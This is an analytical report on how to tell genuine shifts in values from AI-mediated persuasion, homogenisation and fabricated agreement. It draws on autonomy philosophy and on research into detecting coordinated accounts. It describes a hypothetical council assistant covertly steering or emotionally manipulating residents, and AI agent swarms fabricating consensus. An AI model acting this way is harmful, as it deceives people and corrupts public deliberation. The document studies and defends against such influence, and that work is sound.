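# Detecting AI-mediated persuasion and the homogenisation of values in populations

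## Five explanations for the same rise in agreement

AI-mediated persuasion is the influence that AI systems, or people using them, have on what others believe, value and do. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of views or expression across a population, whether or not anyone intended it. The two subjects overlap when people who use the same AI system appear to agree more with one another. They may have reached agreement through their own reasoning, someone may have steered them towards it, or the increase may not be real.

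In a hypothetical city, the council introduces a single AI assistant that answers residents' questions, summarises the local news and runs the council's public consultations. The share of residents who put safety before privacy rises from 55% before the assistant arrives to 85% two years later. Putting safety first is a value, a lasting view of what matters, and residents draw on it when they think about street cameras, police access to phone records or searches of school lockers. The council now cites the 85% figure to support installing street cameras.

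Out of every 1,000 residents, 550 used to put safety first and 850 now appear to. Five explanations could account for the extra 300.

- Residents met good reasons. Facts and arguments reached them, through the assistant or otherwise, and 300 people weighed these and changed their minds.
- Someone directed the assistant to steer them. The council, the supplier or an intruder set it up to favour safety, and 300 people moved without a fair view of the other side.
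- Everyone used the same assistant and drifted the same way. Its habits of answering lean slightly towards safety, nobody planned the lean, and 300 people picked it up.
- The agreement is unreal. Fake participants can fabricate it: if 2,000 of them join 1,000 real residents whose views have not moved, an online consultation will show 2,550 out of 3,000 for safety, which is 85%. Or residents conceal their dissent, and 300 people who still put privacy first no longer admit it.
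- Something else changed. A crime wave frightened people, or 300 residents who cared about privacy moved away and 300 who cared about safety took their flats, or the pollster dropped the "undecided" box and the 300 people who used to tick it now tick "safety".

A poll cannot distinguish these explanations, because all five produce the same pair of percentages. Interviewing the same people both times would reveal a change of tenants. It would not separate good reasons from steering or from a shared assistant, since in each case the same resident said "privacy" two years ago and sincerely says "safety" today. Asking residents why they changed their answer is of limited help, because people can be unaware of what influenced them. In this city the assistant also runs the consultations, so it may have caused the change it is collecting evidence about.

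More than one explanation can be true at once. A crime wave might account for ten points of the thirty-point rise, and the assistant's one-sided summaries of the crime wave for another ten. In that case, the question "did the residents choose this?" has no single answer for the whole city, and an investigator has to ask how much of the rise each explanation accounts for.

### What the assistant is and how it reaches people

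The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an immense body of text and then produces new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the stages in which developers build such systems. In pre-training, they feed the model huge quantities of data for weeks or months to give it a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine it for use, often by rewarding outputs people prefer and penalising outputs they dislike. They then connect the model to a chat interface, filters and web access. Another company may build its own service on top, and updates continue after release.

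A lean towards safety can enter at any of these stages, in most cases without anyone intending it. The training text may have included more articles about burglary than about surveillance. The people whose preferences set the rewards may have liked cautious answers. Or the contractor that built the city's service may have instructed the model to stress public order. In each case, every resident who asks uses the same model, so one update can change the answers for all of them at once.

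The model's lean can then reach a resident in several ways. She asks the assistant whether cameras are a good idea, objects to its reply, and it answers her objection. She asks for help with a letter to the council and signs wording she would not have chosen. She reads its summary of a long report, which includes the crime figures but leaves out the chapter on misuse of footage, and she sees the news article it ranked first. Someone may also use the model to run fake accounts, so that she comes across twenty invented neighbours who favour cameras.

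Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, argue that AI systems in this go-between role not only pass on people's preferences but also change which agreements people can reach, by drafting messages, brokering disputes and allocating attention. One of their examples, which closely fits the city's consultations, is moderation software that reduces harmful conflict but may also remove productive disagreement, and so tilt a whole population towards consensus.

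### Persuasion, manipulation and intention

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes, values or does, and much of it is harmless or beneficial. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines rational persuasion as influence that has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, and deception is a kind of manipulation that deliberately plants false beliefs. If the assistant shows a resident the burglary figures and what cameras achieved in other cities, it is persuading her rationally. It is manipulating her if it learns that she lives alone and then opens each reply with a story about a break-in, even if every story is true.

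*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* also requires that manipulation be deliberate. That condition is hard to apply to software, which may have started using the break-in stories only because they kept people talking. It is more useful to define manipulation by how it works and to ask separately whether anyone intended it.

Secrecy is another common mark of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulation is often covert and is most dangerous when people do not fully realise how their judgement is being shaped. But persuasion can be secretive without bypassing reason. Suppose the council quietly instructs the assistant to volunteer the case for safety and to give the case for privacy only on request. Each argument a resident hears may be sound and open to checking, but she cannot check how the arguments were selected because she does not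 know that anyone selected them. If the city comes to agree in this way, the result is an engineered consensus, meaning agreement that someone, or a system's objective, deliberately brought about by means people could not examine or contest. The consensus is engineered whether or not each conversation was manipulative, which is debatable.

Homogenisation raises a different difficulty, since people can come to sound alike while still thinking differently. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) measured how similar the entries within each contest were on Kaggle, a website that hosts programming contests, comparing both the text of the code and the approach behind it. The text had grown more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that the approaches had converged. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reaches a more serious conclusion about prose. Its review of earlier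 studies reports that people who write with a model drift towards a common style, even across models from different companies, and it argues that the convergence extends beyond surface features. Both findings could be right, because a contest entrant can score higher by finding a better method than the one the tool suggests, while a resident giving an opinion about cameras has no score to improve.

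This can happen without anyone planning it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models the process mathematically as a loop in which writers adapt their language to a shared model, and the model may in turn be adjusted to them. Over many rounds, the population can lose variety, though each writer may become easier to understand. Personalised models can preserve the differences between writers, but only under certain conditions.

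A change in people's values does not show that anyone intended it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns, which can happen without anyone planning it. Intended influence can also have unintended effects. Guilbeault and colleagues give the example of an AI system that promotes vaccination and unintentionally changes how people regard medical authority and collective responsibility. Nor does intent show that the influence worked. The council might have ordered the assistant to promote safety without changing anyone's views, while a crime wave caused the rise in agreement. Investigators therefore need separate evidence of each, comparing people to establish an effect and examining instructions, training objectives and correspondence to establish intent.

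### From manufactured consent to private conversation

People have suspected for about a century that public agreement may be deliberately produced. In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of the manufacture of consent, a technique he thought psychological research and modern communications had greatly improved. Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, defended the practice in *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), calling it "the very essence of the democratic process" because it rests on the freedom to persuade. He argued that leaders in a crisis often cannot wait for the public to understand, but conceded that demagogues could use the same methods just as successfully. Bernays liked to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he the practice, and several historians believed him. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, compared the two men's books and concluded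 that Bernays had reversed Lippmann's argument, since Lippmann condemned the publicity agents whom Bernays celebrated. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the will of the people seen in politics is largely a "manufactured will", produced by the political process it is supposed to direct. He thought citizens were most exposed to this in national and foreign affairs, and somewhat less in the affairs of their own town. If he was right, opinion on a local issue such as street cameras is among the harder kinds to manufacture.

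Bernays counted almost 1,800 daily newspapers and about 2,000 radio stations in the United States, and his "engineer of consent" had to work largely through such outlets. An opponent could read the same newspaper and write a reply. The city's assistant talks to each resident in private, so her neighbour sees none of it. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan describe a move from static messages to continuing exchanges that respond to a person's beliefs and motives, and they cite evidence that the resulting shifts in attitude can last for weeks. They suspect, though, that the main risk may lie less in the force of any one message than in scale, speed and coordination. Language models already have the scale, since over a billion people have taken them up, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

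Research on the public has also changed. Bernays wanted his engineer to interview editors, union officials and clergymen before a campaign, and he was pleased that the interviews also helped to enlist them. An assistant that runs consultations can learn what residents think and influence them in the same conversation. Guilbeault and colleagues point out that the model best able to predict a person's beliefs is also best placed to change them, and that a few corporations and states control the money, computing power and data behind the leading models. Switching assistants may give a resident less of an alternative than switching newspapers gave a distrustful reader in 1947, because both assistants may run on the same model.

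### False alarms and missed cases

Anyone trying to tell the five explanations apart can raise a false alarm by judging an agreement to be engineered, machine-made or fake when residents reached it for good reasons, or when crime simply rose. They can also miss a case by accepting an agreement as the residents' own when steering, a shared assistant or fabrication produced it.

Schumpeter saw that an observer can mistake a genuine want for a manufactured one, or the reverse. He remarked that a professor may see only the advertiser's arts in a factory girl's finery, when it may be all she craves. But he admitted that closer analysis might reveal some organised effort behind bursts of public feeling that he believed were genuine. He also granted that past propaganda is among the causes of genuine wants, which is why the line between a genuine and a manufactured will is so hard to draw, and why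 philosophers have built theories of autonomy around it.

Similarity between people is weak evidence of covert influence. Guilbeault and colleagues report experiments in which large, separate groups invented categories for unfamiliar things and arrived at strikingly similar systems. A preference shared by fewer than a fifth of a group's members could be enough to produce this result. Similarity between language models is also easy to misread. In 2025 a much-discussed paper argued that models were converging into an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that the original work had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Answers to the same question resemble each other whoever gives them, so some of the measured convergence came from the question. How much came from the models is unknown, because nobody had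 measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be. An investigator in the city could make the same mistake with letters about cameras, which would be similar partly because they share a topic.

A false alarm in the city hurts residents who thought the matter through and are then told that their opinion does not count. It also gives the losing side, or an official who dislikes the result, a pretext for setting the result aside. And it deprives people of useful help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that measures against manipulation will probably curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI, and Hinds and colleagues point to conversations with AI that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A missed case first hurts the privacy-minded minority, who lose protections to a majority that may not exist. It also wrongs the residents whom the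 assistant steered, who can't easily complain because the view now feels like their own.

The share of alarms that are false depends as much on how often agreement is engineered as on how good the test is. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 sharp rises in agreement are engineered, and that a test catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 engineered cases and 95 others, so about two in three alarms will be false. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, and only better evidence can reduce both errors. Until the council has such evidence, how strict a test it uses should depend on what it plans to do with the 85%. A one-year trial of cameras leaves time to discover a mistake, but permanent police access to phone records does not, so the council has good reason to investigate even a weak suspicion before granting it.

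## What makes a shared value chosen

The council has to decide what evidence about the extra 300 residents should establish before it looks for any. A chosen shared value is one that many people hold because each could weigh it against live alternatives and could still revise it. This definition borrows from several philosophical accounts of what makes a value a person's own, which disagree with one another. Most of these accounts concern individuals, and some come from debates about free will and moral responsibility, but the disagreements also apply to a city.

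### Endorsement and history

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that whether a person acts freely depends on the structure of her will at the time she acts. First-order desires are desires to do things, and second-order desires are desires about one's own desires. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. She acts freely when that desire does move her. His unwilling addict takes the drug because he craves it, but he wants not to act on the craving, so he acts against his own will. If we extend this from desires to values, a resident has chosen safety if she puts it first and, on reflection, wants to be someone who does.

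An interviewer could find this out quickly, without asking about the past. Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing in 2002 that if a manipulator gave a person an entirely new character, she would still be responsible for what she then did, because circumstances outside our control shape all of us.

*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes how John Christman built on the higher-order theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin by also considering how a person acquires her beliefs and desires. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020) sets out Christman's 1991 conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.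 Because she is judging the process that formed the desire, a resident might be glad that she values safety and still object when she learns that the assistant opened every reply by mentioning a break-in because she lives alone.

Alfred Mele gave the best-known argument that a value's history matters in 1995. In his example, Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers who have each reflected for years on what they value. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values philosophy above almost everything else, while Beth values other things more. Their dean wants more output, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to install the same values in Beth overnight and erase the competing ones. Beth then examines her new values and endorses them wholeheartedly. She now meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Ann does, yet most readers think that only Ann's devotion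 is her own.

Some properties depend on a thing's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will gives the examples of a sunburn and a genuine dollar bill. A burn from a stove is not a sunburn, even if it looks identical. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that several philosophers take the same view of autonomy. They hold that a person is autonomous only if her past was free of certain kinds of manipulation, whatever her current state of mind.

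Philosophers disagree about how much history to require. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) asks whether responsible agents need a history of the right kind or only need to lack one of the wrong kind, and he tests the question on imaginary adults who have just come into existence and so have no history. If residents need a good history, the city council has to find out how each of them reasoned. If they only need to lack a bad one, the council can presume that their values are their own and look for evidence of a bad history.

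Mikhail Valdman has argued that a desire becomes a person's own when she deliberately decides that it is worth keeping and acting on, whatever its origins. *Autonomy and History* replies that this is too demanding, since many autonomous desires lack proper origins, such a decision, or both. That seems right for a value like safety. Many residents who put safety first before the assistant arrived had never deliberately decided to, and it would be strange to tell them that the value wasn't theirs.

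### Sour grapes, hidden influence and faulty states of mind

A person's values can also go wrong without anyone interfering. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, because the fox's wants shrink to fit what he can get without his being aware of it. He contrasted it with character planning, which means deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as a Stoic might. In the city, some residents may have stopped caring about privacy because they became convinced the cameras were coming anyway. They would sincerely report that safety matters more, but they would believe this because the other option had disappeared.

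Philosophers disagree about what makes interference by someone else manipulative. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) describes as especially influential the view of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal cues and misdirection. It fits guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure less well, because most people call these manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and his colleagues answer that a person who can see the pressure still makes her own decision, so she has been pressured or has given in to a bad reason, but has not been manipulated.

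Noggle's own account concerns what the influence does to its target. In 1996 he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. Manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of these ideals. His 2025 version, the Mistake Account, also covers pressure, which it treats as a way of getting someone to make another kind of mistake, acting against her own better judgement.

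Suppose residents underestimate burglary, and the council secretly instructs the assistant to mention the true figure whenever it can. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence view, but probably not on Noggle's, because residents end up with a more accurate belief. Now suppose a police campaign announces that it means to frighten people, then frightens them far more than the risk warrants. This can count as manipulation on Noggle's view, but not on the hidden-influence view of Susser and his co-authors. Noggle's approach is closer to the definition of manipulation used for the city, so an investigator there has to check for secrecy separately.

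### Fair deliberation

In the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a rational discussion. Under the rules he adopted for such a discussion, anyone capable of speaking may take part, question any claim, introduce new ones, and express attitudes and needs, and no one may use coercion to prevent this. Participants should be persuaded only by the better argument. Habermas distinguished talk meant to reach understanding from talk meant to get a result out of the listener, and he thought it especially damaging when people disguise the second as the first.

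The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a related condition on persuaders. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, they should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A councillor who wants cameras to raise property prices but talks to residents only about their children's safety would break this rule, even if everything he said was true.

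A thousand private conversations with an assistant, however good, do not amount to a public discussion by Habermas's standard, because the shopkeeper never has to answer the tenant whom the police once mistook for somebody else. But no real debate has fully met the standard, so it is more useful for judging how close a discussion comes than for deciding whether it passes.

### Why a survey of attitudes cannot settle the matter

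The case of Ann and Beth suggests a general argument, which can be called the indistinguishability argument.

1. Whether a person has chosen a value depends partly on how she acquired it.
2. Two people can have the same present attitudes and have acquired them in different ways, one of which counts against choice.
3. A survey of present attitudes records nothing else.
4. So no survey of present attitudes can settle whether people chose the value.

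The third step applies to residents' accounts of how they came to put safety first, because these accounts are beliefs they hold now about the past. Beth does not know about the brainwashers, so she would sincerely give a wrong account of how she came to hold her values.

Frankfurt denies that it matters how a person acquired a value. If he is right, we can settle the question with a survey, provided we ask residents what they endorse on reflection and not merely which value they would tick. But he must then accept that Beth's new values are fully hers. Some philosophers on his side try to avoid that conclusion. Matheson (2018), in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, proposes that a person owns an attitude if it belongs to a coherent set of her psychological states or partly rests on one. A value installed overnight might fail this condition because it would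 fit badly with her memories, friendships and habits. But the brainwashers could be more thorough. *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018) points out that we can stipulate that a manipulated Beth also deliberates in a way that responds to reasons, and that her reasoning is consistent with her new character. We can change the example in the same way to meet any other condition on her present state.

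This dispute may never be resolved, but whoever is right about Beth, the history of a value matters when someone cites it as evidence. Even if Beth's values are her own, her dean could not cite her enthusiasm as evidence that his plan was a good one, because he instilled it in her. Likewise, if the council steered residents, it can't cite the 85% in support of its cameras.

In a thought experiment, an author can stipulate that people share the same attitudes but have different histories. That premise is less secure in a real city, because how someone came to hold a view usually leaves traces in her other attitudes. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that someone who plans her character ends up with a coherent set of preferences, while someone with sour grapes does not. The fox may call the grapes sour but still prefer sweet food, and be unable to explain why these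 grapes should differ. Similarly, a resident who has weighed privacy against safety can often say what would change her mind, while one who absorbed the view from her assistant may not know how to respond when somebody raises the misuse of footage.

The council could put the best privacy argument to the 300 new supporters and record who can answer it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of people who reasoned their way to favouring safety can give a sensible answer, and 40% of people who were steered there can too. If 165 of the 300 (55%) give one, the most likely explanation is that 150 reasoned and 150 were steered. The council would have learned something about the group but little about individuals, because 60 of the 165 who answered well would be people who were steered.

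Even that estimate requires the two rates, which the council can get only by studying people whose histories it already knows. The rates may also change. An assistant that argues well gives people good replies to objections along with the view itself, and many people who once thought a question through have forgotten their reasons. So a probing survey can shift the odds considerably, but interpreting its results requires records or experiments on how people acquired their views.

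### Upbringing and culture

People don't choose their parents, their first language or the stories they hear as young children, all of which shape their values. If a value with outside causes can't count as chosen, it seems that nobody has ever chosen one, and there is no reason to single out the influence of an AI assistant.

Frankfurt's supporters accept that outside causes shape everyone and conclude that such causes don't stop a value from counting as chosen. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, defends this position using a story by the novelist Greg Egan in which the narrator has a brain implant modelled on 4,000 dead donors and can set how much he enjoys things. Cyr argues that people like us can be free without having had control over the character we act from.

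Those who think a value's history matters have to say which causes are bad. Christman's account can accept most upbringings and reject some, because an adult who looks back at how her parents taught her to be careful will usually not object, but one whose parents beat obedience into her may. Mele's account depends on whether an influence bypassed the person's existing capacities for controlling her own mental life. Beth had these capacities, and the brainwashers bypassed them. A small child has few to bypass, and she develops them through a decent upbringing. This fits a more general reply, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that depending on other people need not conflict with deciding one's own course.

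The fact that no manipulator planned a person's upbringing affects who can be blamed for her values, but it doesn't settle whether those values are her own. De Marco examines theories that treat the manipulator as what makes the difference, and describes their standard problem, which is that one can remove the manipulator from the story and leave everything else the same. If a freak electrical storm had rewired Beth's brain in exactly the same way, her new values would seem no more her own.

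The council might also be drawn to the opposite mistake, arguing that there is no harm in picking residents' influences because they will absorb some whatever anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small design choices that steer people's decisions, with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes.

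The assistant differs from an ordinary upbringing mostly in degree. Children often hear different views from their parents, teachers, friends and newspapers, while a single assistant pushes everyone toward the same views. An isolated village with one church and one schoolteacher did much the same. Inventing a principle to exempt the village seems less honest than accepting that its shared values were also less fully chosen.

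### From one resident to a whole city

A council can engineer a consensus by secretly instructing an AI assistant, even if each conversation is acceptable on its own. Suppose there are six good arguments for safety and six for privacy, and the assistant has time for six in total. A resident who hears four for safety and two for privacy has no cause for complaint, since a fair-minded friend might have chosen the same ones. But if the council has told the assistant to give everyone that mix, 1,000 residents hear 4,000 arguments for safety and 2,000 for privacy. The unfairness is in the rule, so a person reading one transcript would not see it.

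The council could persuade more residents by matching arguments to people. The assistant tells a mother about the route to school and a shopkeeper about theft, so each gets the true and relevant point most likely to persuade them. Neither hears the objections the other would have raised, and no resident considers the whole case for cameras.

It could even produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics such as gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". If the consultation offers cameras and better street lighting as a single package, people who want the lighting will vote for both, and every vote will be real, unlike in fabricated agreement.

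A shared value can also be chosen even if manipulation first led some people to it. Suppose the assistant manipulated 200 residents with break-in stories, a newspaper exposed it, and the city then argued about cameras for six months, with residents everywhere hearing both sides. If 85% still put safety first afterwards, their agreement could reasonably be called chosen. Manipulation may also be too rare to matter. If it accounts for 30 of the 850 supporters, removing them leaves 82%. To judge the consensus, the council therefore needs to know how the conversations were distributed, what people could hear elsewhere, and what happened afterwards, as well as whether each conversation was manipulative.

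### Three hard cases

Suppose a council's AI assistant tells residents only true things, almost all of which favour safety. Frankfurt has no objection so long as residents endorse the result. Susser and his co-authors would call it manipulation if the council hid the selection. Noggle could say that residents pay too much attention to one set of facts, or that they falsely believe they have heard balanced advice. Christman's answer depends on whether the resident minds when she finds out about the selection. Dowding might allow it if the council believes its own reasons.

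A barrister also gives only one side, but people don't consider this manipulation because the jury knows her role and hears from the other side too. One-sidedness is harmful when people mistake an advocate for a neutral adviser and don't hear from an opponent. If the council labels the assistant as a campaigner for safety and funds another to campaign for privacy, the same sentences become much less objectionable.

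Convergence can be unintended, as when the assistant leans towards safety by accident and residents' values gradually shift the same way. Susser and his co-authors count influence as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it, so they wouldn't count this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser requirement from Michael Klenk, who proposes that manipulation is a kind of negligence in which the influencer disregards whether the method shows people any reasons. On his view, a supplier that never checked the assistant for a lean might be at fault.

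A value can fail to be chosen even if nobody engineered it, as when the storm rewires Beth or the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An investigator who finds that the council didn't engineer the agreement still has to ask whether residents could weigh the alternative.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 residents vote to adopt whatever the assistant recommends on public order, because they think it is better informed. Two years later, all 700 put safety first. Dworkin held that an autonomous person may decide to live at someone else's command, so he could count their value as chosen. Deferring is easier to justify on facts than on values. A patient can sensibly trust a doctor about which drug works and still decide for herself whether a longer life is worth the side effects.

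*Beyond History* takes up Mele's point that full autonomy covers continuing to hold an attitude as well as developing it. A vote to defer in the first year does not make deference a choice in the fifth if residents have by then lost the habit of forming their own views, or the information they would need to withdraw. The 300 who voted against never chose to defer, so the deference counts as a choice only for the 700 who voted in favour, and only as long as each of them could realistically take it back.

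### A graded working standard

No single account handles all of these cases, but the cases suggest four conditions that an investigator can check, each a matter of degree. The conditions apply to people who sincerely hold the value, so Frankfurt's endorsement comes first.

| Condition | Well met | Partly met | Poorly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Residents know the figures for crime and for misuse of footage | What they know is true, but one side's figures are missing | They rely on false figures |
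| Live alternatives | They hear the privacy case from people who believe it, and the decision is still open | They can get the privacy case if they ask | They think the cameras are coming whatever they say |
| Influence open to inspection | The council publishes its instructions to the assistant | The council admits that it gives instructions but keeps them private | Nobody outside knows that there are instructions |
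| Freedom to revise | People can change their minds at little cost, and some do | Changing sides costs them friends or standing | They can no longer form a view without the assistant |

Noggle's account supports requiring accurate information because it treats a false belief as the clearest kind of faulty mental state. Habermas's account also supports it, since people cannot follow the better argument if its facts are wrong. Christman's support is weaker because he requires only minimally rational reflection.

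Elster's *Sour Grapes* gives the strongest reason to require that people have real alternatives to a shared value before it counts as chosen. It uses the fable of the fox who stops wanting the grapes when he can't have them to show that people may hold a preference only because the alternatives are out of reach. Habermas's rule that anyone may introduce any claim into a discussion gives another reason for the requirement.

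Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum are the obvious sources for the condition of openness to inspection. Christman's account also needs it, because a resident can only resist a process she can examine. No one understands every cause of her own opinions, which raises the question of how much to disclose. Susser and his co-authors suggest a sensible limit. People needn't know the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, but the purpose they assume it has should be the real one.

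Mele and *Beyond History* support freedom to revise, as does Valdman, whose test requires a person to decide whether a value is worth keeping. Frankfurt's account also gives it some support, since someone who no longer endorses a value but cannot give it up resembles his unwilling addict.

The four grades should stay separate. Averaging them would let excellent information make up for secret instructions and hide which problem needs fixing. The council should also grade the 550 residents who already put safety first before the assistant arrived. If most of them picked up the value from their parents and never heard the other side, it would be unfair to hold the 300 newcomers to a higher standard.

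Using any standard like this carries a political risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire's criticism of two economists who attributed consumers' choices to manipulation. She suspected they did so because the choices looked irrational to them, and the entry adds that talk of manipulation can be used to override people, especially those outside the elite. A low grade therefore justifies going back to residents, but not overruling them. If the 550 and 120 of the newcomers do well on all four conditions, the council can rely on 67% support. It can give the other 180 the missing figures, the privacy case and the assistant's instructions, and ask them again.

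## Fabricated voices and concealed dissent

The four conditions apply only to people who exist and mean what they say, so before the council asks how 300 more residents came to put safety first, it should check that they did. An investigator looks for fake participants by comparing accounts, and for concealed dissent by giving real people a safe way to disagree.

### How investigators find coordinated accounts

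A single fake account can look ordinary, so researchers look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than separate people would. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) assume that genuine users act somewhat independently of each other, and treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination.

To apply this to the city's online consultation, an investigator first chooses traces that coordinated accounts would probably share. These might be the wording, links and photographs in their comments, the times they post, the accounts they repost, or the names and creation dates on their profiles. She records which accounts left which traces and connects the accounts that have many in common. She gives rare traces more weight, because thousands of people link to the council's home page but few link to the same obscure blog about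 burglary. Then she finds the tightly connected clusters and reads what their members posted.

In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that had used the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 such accounts. On the day they illustrate, the largest group had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that sent the president a call for gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. The owners may well have been real people who supported gun control and let the app post for them.

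Similarity alone is weak evidence of coordination, because busy accounts resemble each other by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compare two pairs of accounts from a Cuban information operation. Each pair had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers simulated how similar each pair would be by chance, given the accounts' activity and the hashtags' popularity. Chance produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair, since people who post all day end up using most of the popular hashtags.

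Silva and colleagues then combined hashtags, links and reposts to rank accounts from nine operations and ordinary accounts by how suspicious they looked. Their best version scored about 0.75 on average, meaning it ranked an account from an operation as more suspicious than an ordinary one about three times in four. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation to worse than guessing for an Iranian one.

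Whether an investigator detects coordination also depends on what they count as chance. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined 26 known operations, looking separately at each type of activity, such as replying or sharing links. The signal was strong enough for a fast test to detect in 84% of these cases when they made little allowance for the ordinary reasons people act at the same moment, but in only 36% when they allowed for posts going viral. Their methods also found a significantly dense cluster almost everywhere, whether or not it matched the operation. When they pooled all types of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the cluster they extracted belonged to the operation, so a council that disqualified everyone in such a cluster would mostly be disqualifying ordinary people.

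Detection also depends on the size of the group. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that unconnected accounts would act so close together in time. The score averages zero for unconnected pairs. In a large network of *n* accounts, one fast test detects a group of *k* coordinated accounts once their average score exceeds √*n*/(*k* − 1). With 3,000 participants, that threshold is about 0.28 for a group of 200 and 2.9 for a group of 20. The formula assumes that pairs are independent and that the group is uniform, so real thresholds will differ, but a small group still has to be far more synchronised than a large one to be detected. Fabricating the city's whole rise would take 2,000 fake accounts, which should be easier to detect than 20 fake accounts tipping a close vote.

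### Why genuine movements set off the same alarms

Suppose a neighbourhood association emails a template letter about burglaries to its 400 members and asks them to send it before Friday's council meeting. The letters will share wording, links and timing, and each will come from a real person who agrees with it.

*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) compared state campaigns with ordinary communities on Twitter and found some of the same coordination in the political communities. It recommends treating coordination as a spectrum, because a yes-or-no classifier can overestimate how many accounts belong to a disinformation campaign. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) described activists and grassroots groups as typically coordinated but authentic, and reported that nobody had yet found an automatic way to distinguish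 authentic from inauthentic coordination.

Activity data may never be enough to show that an account is fake. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish coordinated behaviour, which is exceptional similarity in what users do, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake accounts are central. An investigator can measure similarity from posts, but to establish that an account is fake she has to find out who runs it. Harm has to be assessed separately because, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), authentic groups can do damage and inauthentic ones can be harmless.

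Some campaigns fall between fabricated support and a grassroots movement. In *Trend Alert*, Jakesch et al. (2021) studied an Indian election campaign whose organisers directed supporters to promote chosen messages on Twitter. At least the occasional participants were genuine supporters, but the campaign was not a grassroots movement. If a safety campaign in the city similarly directed its supporters to write letters, the council could fairly count each supporter once, but not use the volume of letters to estimate what the rest of the city thinks.

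The council should therefore treat a cluster as a reason to investigate. It could pick 100 of the flagged participants at random and write to them at their home addresses. If 95 confirm what they wrote, the cluster came from a well-organised association, but if only five do, it was probably fabricated.

### What language models change

Copied text used to be the obvious sign of a fake campaign, but it has become less reliable because a language model can make the same point in many different wordings. *TeleTwin* (2026) reports that bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy when tested on a simulated network of accounts run by a language model. Detectors of machine-written text don't solve this problem, because they classify one message at a time and are unreliable on short posts in several languages.

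Such detectors would be especially misleading in the city, where real residents use the assistant to draft letters that may express exactly what they think. Language models can also make fake participants look more varied, while genuine letters will resemble each other more than they used to because everyone uses the same assistant.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that the next stage is the swarm. A swarm is a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. They worry most about fabricated consensus. People are influenced by what others seem to think, so many apparently independent voices can persuade them that most of their community agrees. The same illusion would undermine the wisdom of crowds,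 which depends on people judging independently.

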